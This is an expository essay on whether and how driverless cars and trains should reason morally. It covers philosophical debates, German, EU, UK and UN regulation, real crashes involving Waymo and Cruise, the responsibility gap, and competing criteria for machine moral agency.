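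Advocates say machines that make moral choices are inevitable because companies will put robots into hospitals, homes and other places where moral questions arise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that almost any machine can hurt someone, so by this argument even toasters would need moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan agreed about toasters but thought some machines were different. They mentioned Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. The operator can make the decision, but a car in an emergency has no time to consult anyone. The car must therefore act alone, though it could do so by following a fixed rule to brake.

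The argument from preventing harm is stronger. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that a lift door that closes on people needs a sensor, not ethics. Formosa and Ryan answered that safety is not enough in three kinds of situation:

- Doing nothing would allow harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

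A machine needs moral reasoning in these situations only if it cannot sensibly leave the decision to a person. Formosa and Ryan's argument about cars looks weaker than it is because they relied heavily on trolley cases. Every day, cars pass between cyclists and lorries, and each car has to divide risk between the cyclist and its own passenger.

Allen and colleagues argued in 2006 that machines were becoming too complex for designers to predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such machines operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it cannot hurt anyone by playing. Robbins later called this approach envelopment and gave the example of a dishwasher, which cleans dishes inside a box where it cannot hit people. The equivalent for cars would be zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan objected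 that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than autonomous cars. Cars could also break down in front of each other inside a zone.

Another argument is that people would trust machines with built-in ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubted that anyone can trust a machine, as opposed to relying on it. Formosa and Ryan distinguished trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Moral reasoning might increase the second kind, but it could reduce the first by making a machine harder to predict, so they concluded that trust does not settle whether machines should have built-in ethics. Predictability matters most to a pedestrian about to cross a road, who needs to know what the car will do.

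Moral machines might also refuse to help people do wrong. A car could refuse to start for a drunk driver, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what it should do if she were fleeing domestic violence. They took this to show how hard it is to define misuse. Formosa and Ryan replied that a car able to consider her danger might do better than one that only measures alcohol. It would also need a way to check whether she was in danger, because other drunk drivers would soon learn to make the same claim. A fully driverless car avoids the problem because its passengers don't need to be sober.

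Some advocates expect machines to reason better than people because machines don't get tired or angry. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins made three objections: the claim assumes that there are objective moral truths, emotions help people make decisions, and people may lose the skill of making moral decisions if they leave them to machines. Formosa and Ryan took the loss of skill seriously but thought people would still have plenty of practice elsewhere. They also described a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a child and hitting a tree, which would kill the driver. The driver can only react by instinct, whereas a car might have time to weigh moral considerations, and they thought this was better whether or not objective moral truths exist. However, it is better only if the car weighs those considerations sensibly. It is also fairer to compare the car with engineers who choose a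 fixed response in advance, because they have months to think about it.

Finally, building moral machines might improve people's understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought researchers would learn more from human psychology. Formosa and Ryan cited Michael and Susan Anderson, whose program MedEthEx learned from experts' judgments about medical cases. The Andersons claimed it found a principle nobody had stated before. The possibility of such discoveries is a reason to build these programs in a laboratory, but not to let them control a car.

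### Leaving the choice to the law and the owner

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) thought that cars do not need moral reasoning of their own. Legislators have already settled many moral questions about driving, such as whether to stop at a stop sign. Other decisions, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, are up to individuals, so the car should follow the values of its owner or user.

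Owners could choose some settings themselves, but most people accept the defaults when they face more than a few choices. The Etzionis therefore proposed an "ethics bot", a program that would infer a person's values from evidence such as their purchases, donations and computer files. If an owner bought recycled paper and gave money to an environmental group, for example, the car might use the air conditioning only on hot days. They cited the Nest thermostat, which learns how warm people like their homes, as a very simple ethics bot, and described anything more ambitious as a research agenda.

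They presented this as an alternative to teaching machines ethics. But a car that stores its owner's values and uses them to choose an action represents ethics explicitly, even though those values come from the owner instead of a moral theory.

The proposal faces a problem when an owner would rather endanger pedestrians than lose time. Etzioni and Etzioni answer that a car will not speed past schools for an owner who likes to, because the law forbids it. They add that society has judged whatever the law leaves to individuals not to be significantly harmful.

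This is less reassuring when the owner stays within the law. The Etzionis say the ethics bot should determine whether a car gives pedestrians a wide margin or goes close to the legal limit, so an inconsiderate owner's car would go close to the limit. The law may leave that choice to the owner because the extra risk in each pass is so small, but the risk adds up over millions of passes, as it did for the fleet that drove 20 centimetres closer to cyclists.

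The people at risk also have no say in the owner's preferences. An owner's values are a reasonable guide for choosing petrol, where the owner pays most of the cost, but not for deciding how closely to pass a pedestrian. Legislators could require cars to leave more room, but the ethics bot would then have less to decide.

Taxis raise another difficulty, because their passengers change with every trip. An ethics bot would need private information about each of them, and two people sharing a taxi might have different values.

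For rare emergencies that neither the law nor the owner's values cover, Etzioni and Etzioni would let the car choose at random whom to harm and have no-fault insurance compensate the victims. Engineers who program a car this way are still making a moral choice. A random choice treats people equally in one sense, but it could send the car onto the pavement when the car might have braked in its lane.

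### Personal and mandatory settings

Others have proposed letting passengers make these choices directly. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor described an "ethical knob" that a passenger could turn from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. Jason Millar argued that engineers who decide whether a passenger should die to save someone else are like doctors who make a life-or-death decision without the patient's consent.

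Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for one mandatory setting that minimises total harm. They thought personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best individually and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose a commuter faces two dangerous situations a year, one inside an automated car and one outside somebody else's. An impartial car gives the person inside and the person outside a 3 in a million risk of death each. A selfish car reduces the risk inside to 2 in a million but raises the risk outside to 6. The commuter's total risk per million is then:

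| | Other cars are impartial | Other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter's car is impartial | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Commuter's car is selfish | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

A commuter is safer in a car that prioritizes its occupants, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, each person's risk is 8, compared with 6 if everyone uses an impartial setting. Making the impartial setting mandatory would prevent this increase.

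The result depends on people spending time both inside and outside cars. With these numbers, if all cars were selfish, someone who faced danger inside a car more than three times as often as outside would be safer, but someone who never used a car would face twice the risk and gain nothing. Because self-interest won't persuade everyone, a mandatory setting also needs a moral argument about fairness to people outside cars.

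Lawlor agreed that leaving the ethics setting to personal choice, and ultimately to the market, would be a problem, but favoured a different rule from Gogoll and Müller's as the one setting for all cars. Under Lawlor's rule, the car's interior would be a safe space, so the car would not drive off a cliff to avoid five pedestrians who had run into the road.

Manufacturers are poorly placed to settle this. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said the company's self-driving cars would give priority to saving the person in the car. Nyholm recounts that the statement caused an outcry and that von Hugo later retracted it, saying it had been taken out of context.

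Millar's comparison with medicine supports only part of the ethical knob. Patients who refuse treatment mostly put themselves at risk, but an egoistic passenger puts others at risk. Regulators could set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and let passengers choose to give them more. Even then, passengers should be able to accept extra risk only for themselves, not for a child in the back seat.

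### What follows for a train

A driverless metro is already an enveloped machine in Robbins's sense, because its tunnels, fences and platform doors keep out most situations that would call for moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to build safe machines therefore suits it well. Wallach and Allen, whom Nyholm quotes, suggested in 2009 that trolley cases in driverless transport might be "one of the first frontiers for artificial morality". But a train cannot choose its own track, so a program that could choose one belongs in the control room.

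Such a program would affect people who have accepted different risks. Passengers accept the ordinary risks of a railway that claims to meet certain standards. Their consent is weak, because many have no other way to get to work and few know what the standards are. Track workers accept a dangerous job on the understanding that the rules will keep trains away from them. Sending a runaway train towards a small crew on a closed track would break that understanding, even if it saved more people. The residents of Commerce, whose houses the freight cars hit in 2003, had not agreed to any such risk.

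There is therefore a strong case for treating closed track as a safe space, as Lawlor treats the pavement, and for making a program look first for a route that endangers nobody. But consent does not settle the imaginary case from 2006, because the five workers had accepted some risk, though not this one, and the child was too young to accept any.

Railways can do more by preventing such cases. The novelist Dorothy Allison, responding to a dilemma about whom to save with a single lifeboat, said the only proper question was why there were not more lifeboats. That is good advice for an operator with money to spend on better brakes or a track where a runaway train can stop safely, though it doesn't help someone who already has to choose. Explicit ethics is most useful in emergencies that this spending cannot prevent, such as a tunnel fire, where a program could compare the danger to different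 passengers and advise the controller.

### What follows for a car

A city could not separate cars from everyone else without making the cars much less useful. Formosa and Ryan's case for explicit ethics is therefore stronger for autonomous cars than for driverless trains, though it depends more on ordinary driving than on trolley cases.

Passengers in an automated car have usually chosen the trip and benefit from it. Other drivers accept the normal risks of traffic, but not necessarily the risk from a car programmed to protect its passengers by putting other drivers in more danger. Pedestrians and cyclists have to use the streets to get around, and hardly anyone has asked them what software they would accept. If the car can shift a little risk from pedestrians and cyclists to its passengers, or give them more room by arriving later, it generally should. To do this well, it needs an estimate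 of the risk to each person. The public has a better claim than the car's owner to decide how much each risk should count.

An emergency leaves the car less time and worse information. Braking in the lane is a sensible default, because other people can predict it and the car does not have to judge who deserves protection. A complete ban on swerving would be too strict, as the truck case shows. Engineers could let the car swerve when the danger to bystanders is low enough, but they would need a numerical threshold, and Lawlor says only that a negligible risk of death is "very significantly less than 1%".

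## What the law requires and who answers for harm

German law regulates a car's choices in an unavoidable crash, but it sets no such threshold. It forbids choosing between people for certain reasons and leaves much of the rest to manufacturers. Parliament based the law on the work of a government commission.

### The German commission's rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it. Its 20 rules put prevention first, so engineers should design cars and roads to keep dilemmas from arising.

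If a crash is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to people. The commission knew this could go wrong, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway, because software could not yet predict such consequences and the simple rule offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases.

The commission thought nobody could write a general rule for choosing between one human life and another. In Germany, it is unlawful for a driver to kill one person to save several others, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame. The court judges afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance.

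The ninth rule still forbids software to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or to "offset" victims against each other. It also forbids people who help create traffic risks to sacrifice people who don't. But under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

The commission explained how both could be true by comparing such programming with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone's overall risk falls. Software that minimises the number of victims could likewise be in the interests of the people it harms, provided it reduces every road user's risk equally.

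This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a car must hit either a lone pedestrian or a group of three. If it chose at random, each of the four would face a 50% risk. If it always spared the group, the lone pedestrian's risk would be 100% and the others' zero. This second policy favours people who usually go out in company. Someone who was alone in 30% of such situations would gain from it, with an average risk of 30%, but someone who was alone in 80% of them would lose.

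The commission itself did not accept that software may sacrifice one person to save several. It said the answer might differ if all of them were already in danger, but its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. They also held that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves. On this view, which is close to Lawlor's, a car need not drive off a cliff to save people on the road, but it may not mount the pavement to save its passengers.

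### What the Road Traffic Act requires

In 2021 the German parliament allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists what their equipment must be able to do. If a crash is unavoidable, the software must prioritize human life above everything else, according to the Library of Congress's (2021) English summary of the Act.

Under the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), a car that cannot avoid endangering one person or another may apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" (*keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale*). *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from parliament's research service, still listed this requirement in May 2026.

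To comply, the software needs certain information:

| Duty under section 1e | What the software must represent |
|---|---|
| Put human life first | Whether an object may be a person |
| Ignore personal characteristics when someone must be endangered | Nothing about age, gender or constitution at that point |
| Stop if continuing would break traffic law | The traffic rules for that street |
| Refuse an instruction that would endanger people | Who could come to harm if the car obeyed |
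| Recognise its own limits | The approved area and the conditions it can handle |

The duty to refuse an instruction comes closest to requiring an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The technical supervisor, a person outside the car, can shut it down or approve manoeuvres. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone and stop safely instead. Its software therefore has to predict danger to people and overrule the supervisor on that basis.

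German traffic rules require drivers to take special care around children and older people, for instance by slowing down, so a car that obeys these rules has to recognise them. But when the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, section 1e forbids it to use age to choose between them. If a planner uses one cost function for both situations, engineers would have to make it account for age in ordinary driving but ignore it when making that choice.

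Because the ban on weighing personal characteristics uses the word "endanger", it applies even if nobody is certain to be hurt. Read literally, it could cover a car passing between a cyclist and a lorry.

The Act also deals with the delivery van that blocks a lane beside a solid line. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a "minimal-risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. It then sends the supervisor a proposed manoeuvre and data about the situation, and it may cross the line only if the supervisor approves.

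In the Deutscher Bundestag document, the definition of this condition required the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. Parliament added the car's passengers before passing the bill.

### What the Act leaves open

Parliament did not adopt the commission's ban on offsetting victims or its rule about sacrificing uninvolved people. It also did not require cars to save the greater number of people. In its reasons for the bill, the government said that any list of specific dilemmas would remain incomplete, so general limits were more suitable.

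The detailed requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. After the outcry over Mercedes, the ordinance added a rule that a car may not put its passengers' protection first if it can save them only by endangering other people. A planner that gives passengers twice the weight of cyclists would break this rule, although it could pass every consistency test. A planner that gives everyone equal weight or favours the cyclist would comply.

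The law does not specify how a car should weigh the number of people at risk, so engineers have to decide. Suppose a car has to pass close to either three pedestrians, at a risk of 0.01 each, or one pedestrian, at a risk of 0.02. Two planners that both ignore personal characteristics can choose differently. One that minimises total risk moves towards the lone pedestrian, because 0.02 is less than 0.03, while one that minimises the highest individual risk moves towards the three, because 0.01 is less than 0.02.

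Many German lawyers would reject counting lives, because the constitution protects human dignity. In 2006, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving others.

Shooting down an airliner makes the passengers' deaths almost certain, whereas a car's planner usually compares probabilities of injury. Road users also face broadly similar risks over time, and nobody knows before a crash who will be in the smaller group. These differences support counting people when the risks are small, but less so when the car is almost certain to kill someone. They hardly support it for a person who nearly always walks alone, because that person would usually be in the smaller group.

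Germany has had little chance to test the Act. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the vehicle authority reported in April 2026 that no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit, although companies were running trials under separate testing permits. Early in 2026, Mercedes and BMW announced they were withdrawing their Level 3 systems, citing high costs and weak demand.

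### European, British and United Nations rules

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems repeats the German ban on weighing personal characteristics and similarly bans putting passengers first. It adds that a car's strategy for avoiding crashes should take people's vulnerability into account. This supports moving some risk from cyclists to passengers, as the Munich planner does. But an older pedestrian is also more vulnerable than a young one, and the car may not use age to choose between them. The regulation does not explain how engineers should reconcile the two requirements.

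It is in force, but in May 2026 EU type approval still covered only small series of at most 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads will be safer because of them. The Act contains no rule about choosing between people. If automated cars cut deaths among car passengers from 60 to 20 but raised deaths among pedestrians from 40 to 45, roads would be safer overall, with 65 deaths instead of 100. The principles would therefore need to include specific protection for pedestrians.

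The Act places responsibility with named organisations. A company must answer for how each authorised car drives, and a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. Withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned to allow pilot services from 2026 and start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

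The United Nations regulation already in use, Regulation 157, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It came into force in 2021 and requires the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The original version defines part of this requirement with a formula. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid hitting it when the time to collision is more than:

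*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared and 0.35 is a delay in seconds. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The formula reflects a judgment about how much skill society may demand of a machine, not about whose life matters more.

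UN negotiators also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which relies on safety management, evidence from the manufacturer and monitoring on the road. They scheduled a vote for June 2026, but such regulations normally take about six months to come into force after a vote, so even on that schedule the new rules could not have applied before early 2027.

Voluntary standards focus on how designers make decisions. Under ISO 39003, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2023, designers of fully autonomous vehicles should show that they have considered ethical questions about road safety, but the standard does not prescribe what the car should do. Designers who follow IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from a professional body for engineers, should find out whom a system affects and what those people value. They must then rank the values, turn them into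 requirements they can check, and keep a record. A company could follow either standard carefully and still build a car that makes poor choices.

### What developers say and do

*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), by Andreia Martinho and colleagues, examines what companies with permits to test automated cars in California wrote about ethics in their business and technical reports. The reports concentrated on safety and cybersecurity and did not discuss trolley cases directly. Companies appeared to prefer designs that kept their legal liability low by following traffic rules and avoiding collisions. The study covers only what companies chose to publish, and it is several years old.

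More recent incidents raise questions about ordinary driving. In late 2025 a school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, including after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall for just over 3,000 vehicles in December. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous to children, so there was no ethical dispute about what the cars should have done.

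Speed is harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A collision at 6 mph involves less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. But the comparison starts when the child appears, and a careful human driver might already have been going more slowly. American regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

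Remote staff cannot always help either. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo taxis stopped at dark traffic lights. The company explained that its cars normally treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes send staff a request for confirmation, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. A German technical supervisor responsible for several cars could face the same problem.

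### The responsibility gap

When a car like these hurts someone, it may be unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as on its original program.
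3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot always predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody can fairly take the blame.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a weapon that chooses to attack soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make unexpected choices, its commander did not control the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

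Matthias's first premise is too strict. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is responsible for letting it loose. A company that releases a car knowing that its behaviour is partly unpredictable may likewise be responsible for the release. Manufacturers can also train a network, fix its parameters and test it before putting it on the road, which gives them more control than Matthias assumes.

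The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving placed responsibility mainly with manufacturers and operators, and wanted them to keep monitoring and improving cars they had already delivered. It compared automated driving with airbags. If an airbag inflates incorrectly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it could reasonably be expected to do. Likewise, nobody may be to blame for some deaths caused by automated cars.

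Under section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act*, the vehicle's holder, usually its owner or operator, must compensate injured victims even when not at fault. The only general exception is *force majeure*, which does not normally include a software failure. For automated driving, the Act doubles the limit on compensation for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million. The technical supervisor is liable only for negligently or intentionally breaching a duty.

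The holder's insurer normally pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that these claims often fail because insurers lack access to the car's data and cannot prove a specific fault. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect when the technology is very complex. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

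These rules determine who pays for harm, but Matthias and Sparrow asked who deserves blame for it. A taxi company can compensate a family promptly without anyone admitting to a bad decision.

Other philosophers look for responsibility in the joint system of people and machine. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that an automated car does not act alone, because people set its goals, supervise it and can change its software. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests in the same year. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Companies can apply the second test before release by naming that person.

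When responsibility is shared, too much of it can fall on the person closest to the crash. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because a person absorbs the blame for a system they only partly controlled. Courts can also hold the manufacturer partly responsible. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

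The same issue arises with Germany's technical supervisor, who must be a human being. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the digital industry association Bitkom, asks legislators to let a company fill the role. The government had rejected this in its bill so that a company's internal organisation would not interfere with the supervisor's duties. A named person is easier to question after a crash. But one employee watching several cars may have little power over staffing or software, so the company should remain responsible for those.

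### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a Cruise taxi braked, hit a pedestrian at about 30 km/h and stopped. It dragged her when it moved off again to pull over.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after certain collisions. This is often sensible, since a car that stays in the road can block an ambulance or cause a second crash. In its recall report, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a car could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

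The software did not register that someone was trapped. According to a technical review that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, a side camera still had part of the woman's legs in view, but the software did not correctly identify or track her. The car drove at up to 12 km/h until a wheel fault made it stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

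A rule against driving over people would not have been enough, because the software did not represent the woman as being under the car. A more cautious default could have helped. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only when the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. After a car has hit a person and lost track of her, no estimate that low could be justified, so the car should stay where it is until someone has checked.

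Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay stopped in similar cases. It estimated that a comparable collision with a risk of serious injury might otherwise have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Americans drive over 3 trillion miles a year, so if every car had the same fault, there would be between 30,000 and 300,000 such collisions each year.

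Cruise's dealings with regulators afterwards made matters worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its suspension order that Cruise had shown the department video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Its written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

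The authorities responded over the following year:

| Authority | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits over safety and misleading information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Imposed a $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
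| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | Agreed to defer prosecution after Cruise admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine |

The three financial penalties, which total $2,112,500, were all for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them. The dragging itself led to the recall, contributed to the suspension and resulted in a private settlement with the woman. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

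The crash is weak evidence for the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because people had chosen the default and could have foreseen that a car might stop on top of someone. But no court decided whether that choice was negligent, and the engineers and managers behind it never had to defend it at trial.

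## What a machine would need to be a moral agent

After the crash in San Francisco, investigators asked what Cruise's employees had done. Nobody blamed the car, although it had no driver when it dragged the pedestrian. Most people would agree that blaming it makes no sense, but they might find it hard to say what the car lacks. Philosophers have proposed at least eight conditions for moral agency, listed here roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

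1. **Acting without direct control.** The machine affects the world while nobody is operating it.
2. **Adapting.** It can change the rules by which it responds, as well as its responses.
3. **Representing moral considerations.** It stores facts, rules or values that matter morally, such as a cyclist's risk of injury.
4. **Acting because of them.** What it stores makes a difference to what it does.
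5. **Understanding them.** It grasps what an injury is and why injuries matter.
6. **Being conscious.** It has experiences, such as pain or regret.
7. **Having free will.** Its choices are its own, in whatever sense a person's choices are.
8. **Being answerable.** Other people can properly ask it for reasons, and praise or blame it.

The order is rough, because a machine can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. For example, the Andersons' medical program MedEthEx represents moral considerations, but it only gives advice and leaves the action to a doctor.

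A machine that acts because of the moral considerations it stores is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense and an artificial moral agent in the weak sense. To be an artificial moral agent in the strong sense, it must also be answerable for what it does. Much of the disagreement is about which of the other conditions a machine must meet before anyone can hold it responsible.

### Agency without a mind

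Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set one of the lowest standards. They ask for three properties:

- **Interactivity:** the system changes its state in response to a stimulus, as when a car brakes for a cyclist.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus, as when a parked taxi sets off at a scheduled time.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules that govern these changes, as when a car starts leaving cyclists more room after several near misses.

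Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. For example, in the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine from matchboxes and beads that learned to play noughts and crosses because its operator added or removed beads after each game. Its rules look fixed to someone who watches a single game, but not to someone who watches a hundred. They look fixed again to an observer who counts the instructions for moving the beads as part of the machine.

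Floridi and Sanders define good and evil at a stated level too. The observer sets a threshold for the recorded features, and an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the observer records only how much room a car leaves when it overtakes cyclists, and sets the threshold at 1.5 metres. A car that leaves 1.4 metres once in a million passes is evil. An observer who recorded only speed might call the same car good. The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the features and the threshold, and most moral disagreements about cars are about those choices.

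Floridi and Sanders do not require free will, mental states or responsibility for moral agency. They separate accountability from responsibility, so a machine can be the source of an evil without deserving blame for it. People can still respond by correcting, disconnecting or deleting the machine. This is moral agency in the weak sense, since nobody holds the machine responsible, although Floridi and Sanders regard such machines as real moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, see an advantage in this view, because when an advanced system does something ethically troubling, people can treat the action as more than a technical fault without pretending that the system is guilty.

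The account is also broad enough to allow animals and organisations to be moral agents. An email filter that learns from its user's clicks would probably qualify as well, because it can do harm by deleting a job offer.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf worried about what the account implies for designers. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. They thought the designer would still be responsible, because the designer's constraints continue to shape how the program changes. The same reasoning applies to a company whose cars learn on the road, since the company decided to let them learn and chose what they could learn from.

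### Sullins and the guide dog

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher John Sullins asked three questions about a robot:

- Is it autonomous, in the sense that no other agent directly controls it?
- Can people make sense of its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm?
- Can they make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone?

If the answer to all three is yes, Sullins counts the robot as a moral agent, even if it is not a person. A robot nurse might qualify if its behaviour towards patients could be explained only as carrying out a duty of care. Sullins does not require proof that the robot is conscious or has free will, which people cannot strictly prove about each other either.

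Sullins compares such robots with guide dogs. According to Balogh (2019), he thinks the breeder, the trainer, the developer of the training programme, the blind user and the dog all share in the moral agency, and that the dog itself deserves praise. The comparison suits cars well because guide dogs learn to refuse a command to step into traffic, and German law requires a Level 4 car to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

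But people have reasons to praise a dog that don't apply to a car. The dog enjoys praise and is more likely to behave well afterwards, but praise doesn't affect software with fixed parameters. People also don't hold dogs morally to blame. If a guide dog led its owner into the road, the trainer would retrain it, and nobody would charge it with negligence. Sullins's kind of responsibility is closer to having a job to do than to being blameworthy, so his definition requires more of a moral agent than Floridi and Sanders's does, but less than the strong sense.

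The answers to his questions about intention and responsibility also depend on the observer. A cyclist may be able to explain a car's behaviour only by supposing that it is trying to protect her, while an engineer who can read the planner's cost function does not need to suppose this.

### The standard view

Kenneth Einar Himma set out a much stricter view in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009). Himma distinguished agents from moral agents. A dog is an agent, and a sophisticated computer might become one, but a moral agent is also accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. This is agency in the strong sense. To have it, something must be an agent that can:

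- make free choices
- deliberate about what it ought to do
- understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

To meet the last condition, a driver has to understand that running someone over is wrong, which is a paradigm case, but doesn't have to solve the trolley problem.

Himma argued that all of these abilities presuppose consciousness. But Behdadi and Munthe note that he thought a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like a human being.

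Himma was reconstructing the view of moral agency that philosophers generally accept, and cited standard reference works, including three encyclopaedias of philosophy, as evidence. These works are good evidence of a consensus but weaker evidence that it is right, because the philosophers who formed it were mostly thinking about people. Brey (2014) describes a similar standard conception, on which only rational adult human beings are moral agents, which excludes young children, animals and inanimate objects.

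Deborah Johnson, another defender of the standard view, argues that an agent must have beliefs, desires and other mental states that together give it a reason to act, and that these states must directly cause its movement. On this view, a car that swerves away from a cyclist has moved for a reason only if it has a belief about her and a desire for her safety. Johnson also thinks that morality makes sense only because human behaviour is not fully determined.

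Behdadi and Munthe found two main arguments that moral agency requires consciousness. The first is that an agent without compassion or other moral feelings could not judge a situation competently. The second is that holding an agent responsible, through praise or blame, seems pointless if it cannot feel pride, shame or remorse. The arguments support different conclusions, because a machine that judged well without feelings would be a counterexample to the first but might still be pointless to blame.

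The philosopher Jen Semler denies that moral agency requires consciousness. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, she argues that a moral agent needs four capacities (action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding) and that something without consciousness could have them all. Her claim is stronger than Floridi and Sanders's because she still requires understanding, which they do not. Wallach and colleagues lean towards the opposite view, describing machine ethics and machine consciousness as "joined at the hip" (quoted in Torrance 2014).

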